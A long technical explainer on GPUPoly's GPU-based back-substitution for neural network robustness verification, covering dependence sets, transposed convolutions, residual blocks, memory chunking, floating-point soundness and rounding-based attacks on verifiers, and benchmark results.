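Hidden bounds that take less computation are too loose for many networks, and the rows of their unstable neurons still have to go back through the layers. GPUPoly does this work on a graphics processor (GPU), which can apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once. *Neural Network Robustness Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Singh and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on GPUPoly, describes a modern Nvidia card as having hundreds of *blocks* that work independently, like the cores of a CPU. Within a block, *threads* carry out the same instruction on different numbers, 32 at a time. A block usually runs best with 128 or 256 threads, because it can switch to another group of 32 while one group waits for data.

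Back-substitution suits GPUs well because the rows of the coefficient matrix M^k do not depend on each other. GPUPoly can give different rows to different blocks and divide the arithmetic within a row among the block's threads. A convolutional layer usually has tens of thousands of neurons, more than enough to occupy a few hundred blocks.

Memory is the harder constraint. Müller and colleagues used a machine with 512 GB of main memory, but its GPU had only 16 GB. GPU memory has grown since then, but so have the networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) still describes GPU memory as the practical limit on verification, because standard implementations keep all weight and coefficient matrices on one GPU.

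In a fully connected network, every neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so GPUPoly uses ordinary dense matrix multiplication. Müller and colleagues wrote their own version because GPUPoly stores each coefficient as an interval to account for rounding. Dense matrices would be very wasteful for convolutions. The layer in the earlier example has 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid. If it has 3 × 3 filters and follows a layer of the same size, each neuron depends on 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 of the previous layer's 65,536 neurons, so more than 99% of the entries in a dense weight matrix would be zero. Müller and colleagues report that standard matrix algorithms ran out of GPU memory on networks with around 100,000 neurons.

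### Dependence sets

GPUPoly avoids storing most of these zeros by working out in advance where the nonzero coefficients can be. The first *dependence set* of a neuron x, written D^1(x), contains the neurons that x reads directly. The next set contains everything that those neurons read, and so on:

D^(m+1)(x) = D^1(D^m(x))

The superscript is the number of steps back through the affine layers. ReLU layers don't change the sets, because each ReLU has only one input neuron. After m steps, the row for x can have nonzero coefficients only for the neurons in D^m(x), so GPUPoly stores only those coefficients.

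The sets depend only on the network's architecture, not on its weights. In the toy network, the dependence set of the output x12 = x10 includes x9 even though the weight of x9 is zero, because the layer is fully connected. GPUPoly may therefore store some zeros, but it can determine the sets before it computes any coefficients.

For convolutions, the sets have a simple shape. A filter reads a square window of positions and all channels at each position. The dependence set is therefore a box, W positions wide and W positions high, containing every channel. Its width follows from the filter width f and the stride s, which is the distance between the windows of neighbouring neurons:

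W^0 = 1, W^(m+1) = (W^m − 1)·s + f

The windows of W adjacent neurons start s positions apart, so the last window starts (W − 1)s positions after the first. Each window is f positions wide, so together they span (W − 1)s + f positions.

GPUPoly also needs to know where the box is. Moving one position to the right in the starting layer moves the box by the *accumulated stride* S, the product of all strides so far. Many convolutions also surround their input with p rows and columns of zeros, called *padding*, which moves the box back by an accumulated amount P:

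S^0 = 1, S^(m+1) = s·S^m

P^0 = 0, P^(m+1) = s·P^m + p

For a neuron in column w, the box starts in column S^m·w − P^m, and the same formula gives its first row. Müller and colleagues state the rules for width and stride and leave out padding for simplicity. Singh and colleagues prove the same rules with padding.

Suppose a run starts from a neuron in column 10 and goes back through three layers with 3 × 3 filters, stride 1 and padding 1. Then W = 7, S = 1 and P = 3, so the box covers columns 7 to 13. If the next layer back has the same filters and padding but stride 2, the values become W = 15, S = 2 and P = 7, and the box covers columns 13 to 27 of that layer's larger input grid.

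All rows that start from the same convolutional layer have the same W at each step, and only the starting position differs. GPUPoly can therefore store each row as a small dense array without listing which neuron each coefficient belongs to. A coefficient's place in the array and the position of the starting neuron are enough to identify that neuron.

Boxes near the edge of the image can extend into the padding. After three steps, the box of a corner neuron covers columns −3 to 3, and only 4 × 4 of its 7 × 7 positions are inside the grid. The others are padding, which is always zero and doesn't depend on any earlier layer. An implementation has to drop their coefficients before the next step, or it would treat the padding as if a filter had computed it. The window format that Singh and colleagues use still allocates space for the full window at every position, including the parts outside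 the grid.

### How long the saving lasts

The table below uses the 64-channel layers from above, with stride 1 and padding 1 so that every layer has the same 32 × 32 grid. The first step is the neuron's own formula, so it needs no multiplication. The matrix sizes assume one bound direction, all 65,536 rows, and four bytes per coefficient.

| Steps back | Window | Coefficients per row | Matrix size | Multiply-adds per row for the next step |
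|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.15 GB | 0.33 million |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 3,136 | 0.8 GB | 1.8 million |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 2.0 GB | 4.5 million |
| 8 | 17 × 17 | 18,496 | 4.8 GB | 11 million |
| 12 | 25 × 25 | 40,000 | 10 GB | 23 million |
| 16 | whole grid | 65,536 | 17 GB | 38 million |

After three steps, each row needs 3,136 coefficients instead of 65,536, and the matrix takes 0.8 GB instead of 17 GB. The window widens by two positions with each step, so the number of coefficients grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. After 16 steps, the window would be 33 positions wide, wider than the grid, and would no longer save memory.

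At that point, the box of a corner neuron still covers only 17 × 17 positions inside the grid, and about 41% of the entries in the full matrix are zero. A verifier could avoid storing these zeros only by giving rows different lengths, which would complicate storage.

Convolution still saves arithmetic after it stops saving memory. Even when a row covers the whole layer, each of its coefficients affects only the 576 neurons that the filter reads. The next step takes 38 million multiply-adds per row, whereas a dense product would take 4.3 billion, about 114 times as many.

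Most image classifiers have coarser grids in their later layers, so the windows of neurons there fill the grid in fewer steps. With a 3 × 3 filter, a window fills an 8 × 8 grid in only four steps. Going back through a layer with stride 2 barely changes the share of the grid that the window covers, because the grid also doubles in width. In the example with column 10, the window grows from 7 of 16 columns to 15 of 32. In a deep network, many rows from the later layers will therefore cover entire layers for most of the way to the input.

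Using these windows combines well with removing stable neurons, because the windows are smallest at the start of a run, when the matrix has the most rows. By the time the windows are large, a network with many stable neurons may have few rows left. PGD-trained networks keep more of their rows and so benefit less.

### Why the rows cannot share a filter

A convolution applies the same weights at every position. The layer in the example has 65,536 neurons but only 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 different weights, excluding the constants. It might seem that back-substitution could combine two filters into one larger filter and use it for all rows.

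The ReLU between the filters prevents this, because it can have a different slope at every position. Singh and colleagues illustrate this using a one-dimensional network with seven inputs, a filter of width 3, a ReLU layer and a second filter of width 3. The first filter produces five neurons and the second produces three. If all weights are 1 and every ReLU is always on, each of the three outputs has the same coefficients over the five inputs it depends on: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1.

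Now let the second of the five ReLUs have the lower line 0, while the others keep the slope 1. The coefficients in the lower bounds are then:

| Output | Inputs it depends on | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 to 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| second | 2 to 6 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| third | 3 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |

The windows are as wide as before, but the three rows no longer have the same coefficients, so each row has to store its own after the first ReLU. For the 64-channel layer, that means storing about 38 million coefficients instead of 36,864 weights, because each of the 1,024 grid positions needs its own set.

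Padding also makes rows differ, even without a ReLU. Singh and colleagues show that two consecutive padded convolutions act like a single filter in the interior of the image, but rows near the border can have different coefficients because their windows extend into the padding.

### The convolution algorithm

When a network evaluates a convolution, each neuron collects values from its window and adds them up. Back-substitution goes the other way. A row has one coefficient for each neuron of layer k in its box, and each of these coefficients has to be spread over the window that its neuron reads in layer k − 1, multiplied by the filter weights. Where windows overlap, the contributions add up. This operation is a *transposed convolution*. (Evaluation multiplies the weight matrix by a column of values, and back-substitution multiplies a row of coefficients by the weight matrix, which is the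 same as multiplying the transposed matrix by a column.)

In the first row of the small example, the output starts with the coefficients 1, 1, 1 over the first three ReLUs. Going through the ReLUs changes them to 1, 0, 1. The first coefficient adds 1 to inputs 1, 2 and 3, the second adds nothing, and the third adds 1 to inputs 3, 4 and 5. The resulting coefficients over inputs 1 to 5 are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1.

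In two dimensions and with several channels, GPUPoly repeats one update:

new[w·s + i][h·s + j][c] += old[w][h][d] · F[d][i][j][c]

Here w and h give a position in the old box, i and j a position in the filter, d a channel of layer k, and c a channel of layer k − 1. The formula for the box's location accounts for padding, so the update uses only positions inside the boxes. The table shows the loops for a row with a 7 × 7 window in the 64-channel example.

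| Loop | Repetitions | How GPUPoly runs it |
|---|---|---|
| positions w, h in the old box | 49 | one after another |
| positions i, j in the filter | 9 | in parallel if the block needs more threads |
| channels c of layer k − 1 | 64 | in parallel |
| channels d of layer k | 64 | each thread adds them up one after another |

The loop over c is the best one to run in parallel because each thread then writes to its own channel. The filter weights for neighbouring values of c are also next to each other in memory, so a group of threads can read them together, which is much faster on a GPU than reading scattered values.

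With 64 channels, running this loop alone in parallel would give a block 64 threads, too few to keep the block busy. If layer k − 1 has fewer than 128 channels, GPUPoly also runs one or both of the filter loops in parallel. In the example, running one filter loop in parallel as well gives 3 × 64 = 192 threads, and each thread performs 9,408 of the row's 1.8 million multiply-adds.

The extra threads have to wait for each other after each position in the old box. For a single position, different filter positions write to different places, so the threads don't conflict. But the next position has an overlapping window, so a thread may have to add to a number that another thread has just changed. When only the channels run in parallel, the threads don't have to wait, because each channel of the new box always belongs to the same thread.

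Because the windows overlap, the new array has to be set to zero only once, before the first window position is processed. The paper's pseudocode puts this step inside the window loops, where it would erase contributions from earlier positions. This is probably a misprint, but implementing the pseudocode as printed would give wrong coefficients.

The same algorithm handles networks that end in fully connected layers. A run that starts in one of those layers uses dense multiplication until it reaches the last convolutional layer, then switches to the loops above. The box already covers the whole layer at that point, so it saves no memory, but the loops still skip the zeros in the filters.

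### Residual blocks

Each block of a residual network has two *branches*. One usually contains one or more convolutions, and the other either copies the block's input or applies a small convolution to it. At the end of the block, the network adds the two results.

GPUPoly takes each row of coefficients back through one branch of a residual block, then through the other, and adds the two results at the layer where the branches split. Suppose two neurons p and q at the start of a block both lie in [−1, 1]. One branch computes q − p and the other copies p, so the block's output is their sum, q. The first branch gives p and q the coefficients −1 and 1, and the second gives them 1 and 0. Adding these gives 0 and 1, so the output is bounded by [−1, 1]. Computing an interval for each branch separately would give [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], which add up to [−3, 3].

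The addition has to come before the run continues to earlier layers. Otherwise, if p is the output of an unstable ReLU, the run could insert the ReLU's upper line for one branch and its lower line for the other, losing precision in the same way BBPoly's summaries do.

The two branches generally produce boxes of different sizes, so GPUPoly has to align them before adding them. If one branch has two 3 × 3 convolutions and the other is a plain copy, a single neuron at the end of the block gives a 5 × 5 box in the first branch and a 1 × 1 box in the second. With padding 1, the larger box starts two columns and two rows earlier, so GPUPoly adds the single position to its centre. The formula for the box's location gives this offset directly.

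The offset between the two boxes is also the same for every neuron if the block halves the resolution. Suppose the first convolution of the long branch has stride 2 and the short branch has a 1 × 1 convolution, also with stride 2. The boxes are then 7 × 7 and 1 × 1, and for a neuron in column w they start in columns 2w − 3 and 2w. The offset is always three columns because the accumulated stride is 2 in both branches.

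The smaller box lies inside the larger one in all the networks that Müller and colleagues tested. If neither box contained the other, their union might not be a box. In that case, they suggest using a box that covers both, which stores some unnecessary zeros but doesn't change the bounds.

A 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2 also leaves gaps. A window of three columns becomes (3 − 1)·2 + 1 = 5 columns wide, but only three of those columns can have nonzero coefficients. In two dimensions, only 9 of the 25 positions can. Singh and colleagues note that such gaps appear whenever the filter is narrower than the stride, so the width rule gives an upper limit on the number of nonzero coefficients, which is not always reached.

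Residual blocks need extra memory because GPUPoly must keep the row from the end of the block while it processes the first branch, then keep that branch's result while it processes the second. For a row with a 7 × 7 window and 64 channels, the second convolution of the long branch reads 5,184 coefficients and writes 7,744. The saved row adds 3,136, increasing the total by 24%.

A back-substitution run can also start at a neuron inside a residual block. It then follows only that neuron's branch back to the start of the block, because the other branch does not affect the neuron, and continues as usual from there.

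The early version of GPUPoly also used residual blocks to decide where to stop back-substitution. On DiffAI-trained networks, it stopped at the first residual block it reached, because Müller and colleagues had found that continuing to the input did not significantly improve precision. On PGD-trained networks, stopping there lost too much precision, so GPUPoly continued to the input. This doesn't quite match the later experiments with DeepPoly_p, in which the last steps added little on PGD-trained networks. Most of the networks in those experiments were much shallower, and the first residual block may be too early a place to stop.

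### Packing the unfinished rows

Removing the rows of stable neurons leaves gaps in the matrix. GPUPoly has to shift the remaining rows into adjacent positions, because the gaps would otherwise still take up memory and might leave some thread blocks idle.

A row's new place depends on how many of the rows before it are unfinished. A *parallel prefix sum* computes the number of unfinished rows up to and including each row, for all rows at once, instead of counting through the matrix one row at a time.

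In the example below, rows 1, 3, 4 and 7 are unfinished and marked with a 1. In the first round, the GPU adds the previous row's number to each row's number. In the second round, it adds the number from two rows before, and in the third, the number from four rows before. Every addition uses the numbers from the previous round, so the GPU can do all the additions within a round in parallel.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
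|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| New place | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | – | – | 4 | – |

The last number, 4, is the size of the new matrix. Each unfinished row moves to the place given by its count, and no two rows get the same place. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, so this simple version needs 3 rounds for 8 rows and 16 for 65,536.

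In this example, the list of neurons that GPUPoly keeps with the packed rows is 1, 3, 4 and 7. For convolutions, GPUPoly needs this list at every step, because the location of a row's box depends on its neuron's position. Neighbouring rows in the packed matrix may come from opposite corners of the image, but their boxes have the same size, so the convolution algorithm works as before.

### Processing the matrix in chunks

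Even with dependence sets, a deep network can need far more memory than a GPU has. Müller and colleagues give the example of two neighbouring layers with 100,000 neurons each, in which every row has grown to the full size of the layer. GPUPoly stores numbers as eight-byte doubles, so the matrix it reads and the one it writes take 160 GB together. Storing separate lower and upper bounds, with an interval for each coefficient, raises the total to 640 GB.

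This is why GPUPoly processes the rows in batches, or *chunks*. It knows the sizes of the dependence sets in advance, so it can calculate how many rows will fit. Let μ be the largest number of coefficients that a single row has in two neighbouring layers together, at any point in the run. The early paper chooses the largest number of rows t for which

64·t·μ ≤ GPU memory in bytes

A coefficient takes 32 bytes if it has an interval for each bound direction, so this rule allows twice the memory the coefficients need, leaving the rest for the weights and other data. In a residual block, μ must also include the saved row.

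In the 64-channel example, a run that ends after four steps has at most 3,136 + 5,184 = 8,320 coefficients per row across two neighbouring layers. About 30,000 such rows fit in 16 GB, so the layer's 65,536 rows need three chunks. If the rows grow to the full size of the layer, only about 1,900 fit, and the layer needs 35 chunks. Even 1,900 rows are enough to give each of a few hundred blocks several rows, so the GPU should still have enough work. A 6-layer network with 230,000 neurons fitted into 16 GB without chunking because its dependence sets had few layers over which to grow.

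Dividing the work by rows doesn't affect the bounds, but other ways of dividing it can. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split both the weight matrices and the coefficient matrices between two GPUs, which reduced the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. In deeper networks, some ReLUs lie between split layers. Computing exact intermediate bounds for these ReLUs would require the GPUs to exchange data at each step, so the method uses interval bounds instead. On a six-layer MNIST network, this changed a lower bound by up to 792. A second method in the same paper splits only the weights and gives exactly the same bounds as a single GPU, but each GPU must hold the full coefficient matrices.

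### What the CPU version does differently

The CPU version of DeepPoly also skips zeros. It stores each row as a list of pairs, each with a neuron's index and its coefficient. A CPU has far fewer cores than a GPU has blocks, so this version works on only a few rows at a time. Since a CPU also usually has more memory, this version doesn't need to plan its memory use in advance.

Such lists are a poor fit for a GPU. Before the program can add two coefficients that contribute to the same neuron of the earlier layer, it has to search the lists for matching neuron numbers. Lists can also differ in length, so threads that carry out the same instruction would often have to wait for the thread with the longest list. In GPUPoly's arrays, the program can find each coefficient's place by simple arithmetic, and neighbouring threads read neighbouring numbers. On their poster for the 2021 paper, Müller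 and colleagues give this sparsity in successive convolutional layers and the control of rounding errors as their two reasons for writing their own GPU functions.

The lists can leave out zero coefficients, which is their one advantage over the array. If a neuron is always off, its coefficient is dropped from the list, while GPUPoly stores a zero in the array and multiplies it by the filter weights. Each list entry takes 12 bytes, four for the neuron number and eight for the coefficient, compared with eight bytes for an array entry. The list therefore takes less memory when more than a third of the coefficients in the window are zero, which is likely in a network where most neurons are always off.

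## How do the bounds stay valid despite rounding?

The substitution rule gives valid bounds if every product and sum is exact. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so a program can follow the rule correctly and still return an upper bound slightly below the neuron's true maximum.

Correctness theorems for verifiers usually don't account for rounding. Singh and colleagues, for example, prove that a program generated by Scepter computes the same bounds as the general analysis "in exact arithmetic". *Floating-point soundness* is the further guarantee that the computed bounds hold on a real machine. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding matters both when the verifier computes the bounds and when the network classifies an image. A verifier that calculated with exact fractions would solve only the first problem,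 because its proof would still assume that the network runs without rounding.

### One sum, three results

Double precision keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, single precision about seven and half precision about three. Take a decimal machine with three digits, and a neuron that computes 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100. The exact answer is 0.8, but the machine's answer depends on the order of the additions:

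| Order | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| left to right | 100.4 becomes 100, twice; then 100 − 100 | 0 |
| 0.4 + 0.4 first | 100.8 becomes 101; then 101 − 100 | 1 |
| 100 − 100 first | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the network then subtracts 0.5 and applies a ReLU, the neuron is off in the first case and on in the other two.

A GPU can change the order of additions because it splits long sums among threads and then combines the partial results. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations across different hardware, also lists scheduling and the merging of several operations into one GPU program as reasons deployed systems' results vary. Some convolution algorithms also compute different products. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five convolution implementations available in PyTorch and found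 that their outputs usually differed in distinct ways after a single layer.

### How GPUPoly widens its bounds

Because GPUPoly's coefficients are intervals, a row of the coefficient matrix describes a whole family of linear bounds. On the three-digit machine, one step through an affine layer works like this:

1. A ReLU's upper line has slope 1/3, which the machine cannot store exactly. The coefficient becomes [0.333, 0.334].
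2. The next layer has the weight −2. Multiplying both ends by it and putting the smaller product first gives [−0.668, −0.666].
3. GPUPoly moves each end outward to the next number that the machine can store, which gives [−0.669, −0.665].
4. It adds this interval to the others that contribute to the same coefficient. It always rounds the sum of the lower ends down and the sum of the upper ends up.

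Rounding outward in step 4 is called *directed rounding*, and Nvidia's GPUs have instructions for it. If the verifier and the network add the same terms in the same order, the network's result can't fall outside the interval, whichever way the network rounds.

Directed rounding alone does not guarantee valid bounds if the network adds the terms in a different order from the verifier. If the verifier starts with 100 − 100 in the example above, nothing needs rounding and its interval is [0.8, 0.8], which excludes the 0 and the 1 that the network might compute. Step 3 widens the interval to prevent this. With three digits, the neighbours of 100 are 99.9 and 101, so the two large terms add up to [−1.1, 1.1]. The final interval is [−0.302, 1.91], which contains all three results.

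Müller and colleagues state that their bounds cover every order of execution. That seems too strong if each term is widened by only one step, as in the code that Murray reproduces. If the sum has ten terms of 0.4 instead of two, a network that adds from left to right still gets 0, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding when added to 100. A verifier that starts with 100 − 100 gets roughly [2.85, 5.2] even with the widening, which excludes 0. The rounding error of a sum can grow with the number of terms, and widening by one step per term does not always cover it. The same thing can happen in double precision, although the gap is tiny compared with ordinary margins. Murray's argument for GPUPoly covers only the verifier's order of summation, and he assumes the claim about other orders.

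### What the intervals cost

Müller and colleagues report that floating-point soundness doubles the memory requirement and more than doubles the number of operations. An ordinary matrix product takes one multiplication and one addition per term. In GPUPoly's code, multiplying an interval by a weight and adding the result takes two multiplications, a minimum and a maximum, two outward steps, and two additions. When both factors are intervals, it takes four multiplications instead of two.

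The standard matrix libraries do not support interval arithmetic, so Müller and colleagues wrote GPUPoly's matrix product using a custom multiply-add operation. They used CUTLASS, a library of templates for GPU matrix code, to divide the matrices into tiles.

Most verifiers avoid this overhead by using ordinary floating-point arithmetic. According to Murray, alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several others assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. Müller and colleagues say that the CROWN-IBP implementation they compare with GPUPoly is also not floating-point sound, so its results can be wrong.

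The argument for tolerating rounding errors is that they are usually very small. One rounding in single precision changes a number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, and the looseness of the ReLU lines is normally far larger than the accumulated error. Rounding error can produce a false proof only if it exceeds both the margin by which the proof succeeded and the slack in the bounds.

### Proofs that rounding makes false

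Jia and Rinard showed how to find inputs for which the margin is small enough. They attacked MIPVerify, a *complete* verifier, which means that it should either prove a property or find a counterexample. Its answers have no slack to absorb rounding errors. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just reports it as robust.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the surrounding box that comes closest to being misclassified.
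3. Make tiny random changes to that image, without leaving the box, until the network misclassifies it.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR10 images with each of the five convolution implementations, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases against Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, and in 50 of 256 against the other four.

CROWN did better on the same MNIST images. It proved 29 of the 32 originals robust but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds happened to keep it from certifying the dangerous cases.

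This protection disappears if the attacker can also choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which every ReLU is stable, so CROWN's bounds have no relaxation error. One of the network's two output scores is fixed at 10⁻⁷, and the other comes from a ReLU whose input can reach 0 but not exceed it. In exact arithmetic the first score is always higher, and CROWN reported the network as robust. But rounding could raise the second score above 10⁻⁷, and Jia and Rinard found misclassified inputs for all five implementations.

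Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also constructed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. Murray describes these networks as having a hidden backdoor, where a trigger in the input changes the classification even though the verifier reports robustness. He also mentions later backdoors that are triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision, rather than by the input.

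Jia and Rinard reject using a safety margin to cover rounding errors, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough. An attacker who controls the weights can scale the scores to make the rounding errors matter as much as they want.

### How often does this happen by accident?

Murray tested ordinary networks as well as manipulated ones. He used a certifier that bounds how fast a network's scores can change with the input, a different technique from back-substitution. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so any false proof must come from rounding in the network.

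False proofs existed for three single-precision networks trained normally on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false proofs at the usual perturbation sizes.

He then added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and changed the output layer to cancel the effect. This repeats the sum 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 100 with larger numbers. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at the usual perturbation size, but the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 false proofs for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. There may be more, since the search doesn't find every counterexample.

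Murray tested this directly for back-substitution by running GPUPoly in double precision with and without the extra widening that accounts for the network's rounding. The verdict was the same for every image in five complete test sets, about 165,000 images in total. The widening therefore prevented no proofs at this precision, and a verifier without it would probably have given the same answers on these networks. The practical risk of leaving it out seems small when developers verify a network they trained themselves, and much larger when the network comes from somebody who benefits from a false proof.

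### Why single precision is harder

Most networks run at lower than double precision. Single precision is the typical default in PyTorch and TensorFlow, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), and some accelerators use 16-bit or 8-bit formats.

GPUPoly's outward step is one unit in the last digit of the precision the analysis uses, so a double-precision analysis gives a guarantee for a network that runs in double precision. ERAN, the package that includes GPUPoly, always selects the double-precision version. A user who runs the network in single precision therefore has no floating-point guarantee, even though the verifier is nominally floating-point sound.

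GPUPoly also has a single-precision version, but Murray found that it proves almost no images robust on most of his networks. To separate the effect of the verifier's rounding from that of the network's, he built a hybrid that calculates in double precision and widens each product by the rounding error of single precision. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and GPUPoly proves robust.

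| Network | Double precision | Hybrid | Single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters. The comparison favors GPUPoly because the hybrid doesn't fully account for rounding in single-precision additions, so a sound version could prove even less. With half precision, the same construction proved nothing on any of the five networks.

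Murray attributes the losses to accumulated widening. GPUPoly widens every product, and each widened coefficient then enters many products in the next layer back, so the intervals grow with both depth and width. The losses might be smaller in convolutional networks, where each sum has fewer terms, but all five networks tested are fully connected.

Murray's certifier accounts for rounding separately. It computes a margin as if arithmetic were exact, then subtracts a bound on how far rounding can move the network's scores for any input in the region. In single precision, its best setting kept 98.3% to 99.9% of the exact-arithmetic proofs for correctly classified images on four of the networks, and 76.6% on CIFAR10. GPUPoly's hybrid kept 1.3% to 99.6%.

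In principle, the exact-arithmetic margin in this argument could come from back-substitution instead of Murray's technique. The verifier would have to compute that margin soundly, then subtract a rounding term once at the end. Murray doesn't test this combination. His rounding bounds would also need to be extended to cover residual networks, and he expects the same for *batch normalization*, a common rescaling step, when it runs as a separate layer.

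Neither approach works in half precision yet. The worst-case error of a sum grows with the number of terms times the error of one rounding. For a CIFAR10 image with 3,072 pixel values, that product is 1.5 in half precision, so the error bound is larger than the terms. Murray's certifier rejects the CIFAR10 network in this format and certifies no images for the other networks. Some accelerators multiply in half precision but add in single precision, which should allow much tighter bounds. Murray leaves this to future work.

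### Verifying the code itself

A verifier could avoid general error bounds by analysing the exact program that runs the network, including its number formats and the order of its additions. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs containing neural network code, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and incorrect ones on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Of the two approaches, only back-substitution is realistic for networks with millions of neurons.

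Jia and Rinard therefore suggest that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations the results cover. An analysis that assumes ordinary sums of products doesn't cover Winograd convolution, for example, because that algorithm transforms the numbers before multiplying them.

### Integers instead of floating point

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the numbers do not overflow. PANDA, the system that Zhong and colleagues present in *Certified but Private*, uses integers because *zero-knowledge proofs* are hard to combine with floating-point numbers, rather than to make the order of addition irrelevant. PANDA produces such proofs of CROWN's bounds, which let a company prove that its network is robust without revealing the weights.

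PANDA multiplies each real number by a large scaling factor and rounds the result to an integer, using 14 bits in most experiments. Multiplying two of these integers also multiplies their scaling factors, so PANDA regularly has to rescale the results, rounding down each time. Rounding down is safe for a finished lower bound but can make an upper bound too small.

The cryptographic proof shows that PANDA carried out the integer calculation correctly, but not that the original floating-point network is robust, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. They measured how much PANDA's bounds differ from CROWN's but did not prove a limit on the difference. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs, the average difference was at most 0.03%, but it reached 6.3% with tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and was 12.6% on a tiny network with 8-bit numbers. PANDA confirmed every property that CROWN had proved, but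 both could still be wrong about the network as it runs.

Zhong and colleagues suggest Azkaban, another zero-knowledge system from 2026, as a possible model for closing part of this gap. Azkaban uses intervals of scaled integers, so its bounds provably remain valid after the conversion. Jia and Rinard propose changing the network as well. If its weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, an implementation can round away small errors and get exactly the result the verifier analysed.

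## What did GPUPoly's experiments show?

In 2021, Müller and colleagues evaluated GPUPoly on 16 networks that classify MNIST or CIFAR10 images and range from 3,010 to 967,000 neurons. They report that earlier verifiers of comparable precision could handle only about 100,000 neurons on this kind of robustness question. The running times include the interval arithmetic that guards against rounding errors.

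### Networks, images and machines

Most of the networks were trained to be easy to verify, seven with DiffAI and four with CROWN-IBP. Two were trained adversarially with PGD, and three had ordinary training. This mix strongly affects the running times because early termination saves much more work on networks trained for verification.

Müller and colleagues used all 10,000 test images for the ten fully connected and convolutional networks, and the first 1,000 for the six residual networks. They excluded the images that each network misclassified and tried to prove it robust on the rest, using one value of ε per network. They used larger values of ε for the networks trained for verification than for the others on the same dataset, so the tests of these two groups differ in ε as well as in how the networks were trained.

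GPUPoly and CROWN-IBP ran on an Nvidia V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory. DeepPoly ran on a 14-core CPU that was faster than the one in the GPU machine.

The experiments compared GPUPoly with DeepPoly, which is equally precise but doesn't use a GPU, and with CROWN-IBP, which uses a GPU but has looser hidden bounds. Müller and colleagues left out complete CROWN on a GPU because the existing implementation ran out of memory on most of their networks. It should have fitted easily in memory for the two fully connected networks, whose hidden layers have only 500 neurons each. A comparison on those networks would have helped to separate the benefit of GPUPoly's algorithms from the benefit of using a GPU.

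### Against DeepPoly on a CPU

The comparison with DeepPoly covers six networks and only the first 500 test images, probably because DeepPoly was so slow. DeepPoly took a median of 309 seconds per image on the largest of these networks, so the full test set would have taken more than two weeks. The speedups in the last column are calculated from the median times.

| Network | Training | Proved, of correctly classified | DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Speedup |
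|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3,010 neurons | ordinary | 334 of 493 | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,000 | ordinary | 428 of 495 | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| CIFAR10, fully connected, 3,010 | ordinary | 219 of 282 | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 48,000 | DiffAI | 441 of 487 | 12 s | 0.537 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional, 62,000 | DiffAI | 127 of 226 | 38 s | 0.730 ms | 52,000 |
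| CIFAR10, convolutional, 230,000 | DiffAI | 138 of 232 | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

Both verifiers produce the same number of proofs. GPUPoly's six medians are identical to those reported for all 10,000 images, so Müller and colleagues probably reused them here. The reuse should hardly matter with differences this large.

The GPUPoly paper reports in its text that GPUPoly is at least 190 times faster than DeepPoly, and up to 250 times faster on ordinary networks and 68,000 times faster on DiffAI networks. The last number agrees with the table, but the other two don't, since the smallest speedup in the table is above 900.

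### Two sets of times for the ordinary networks

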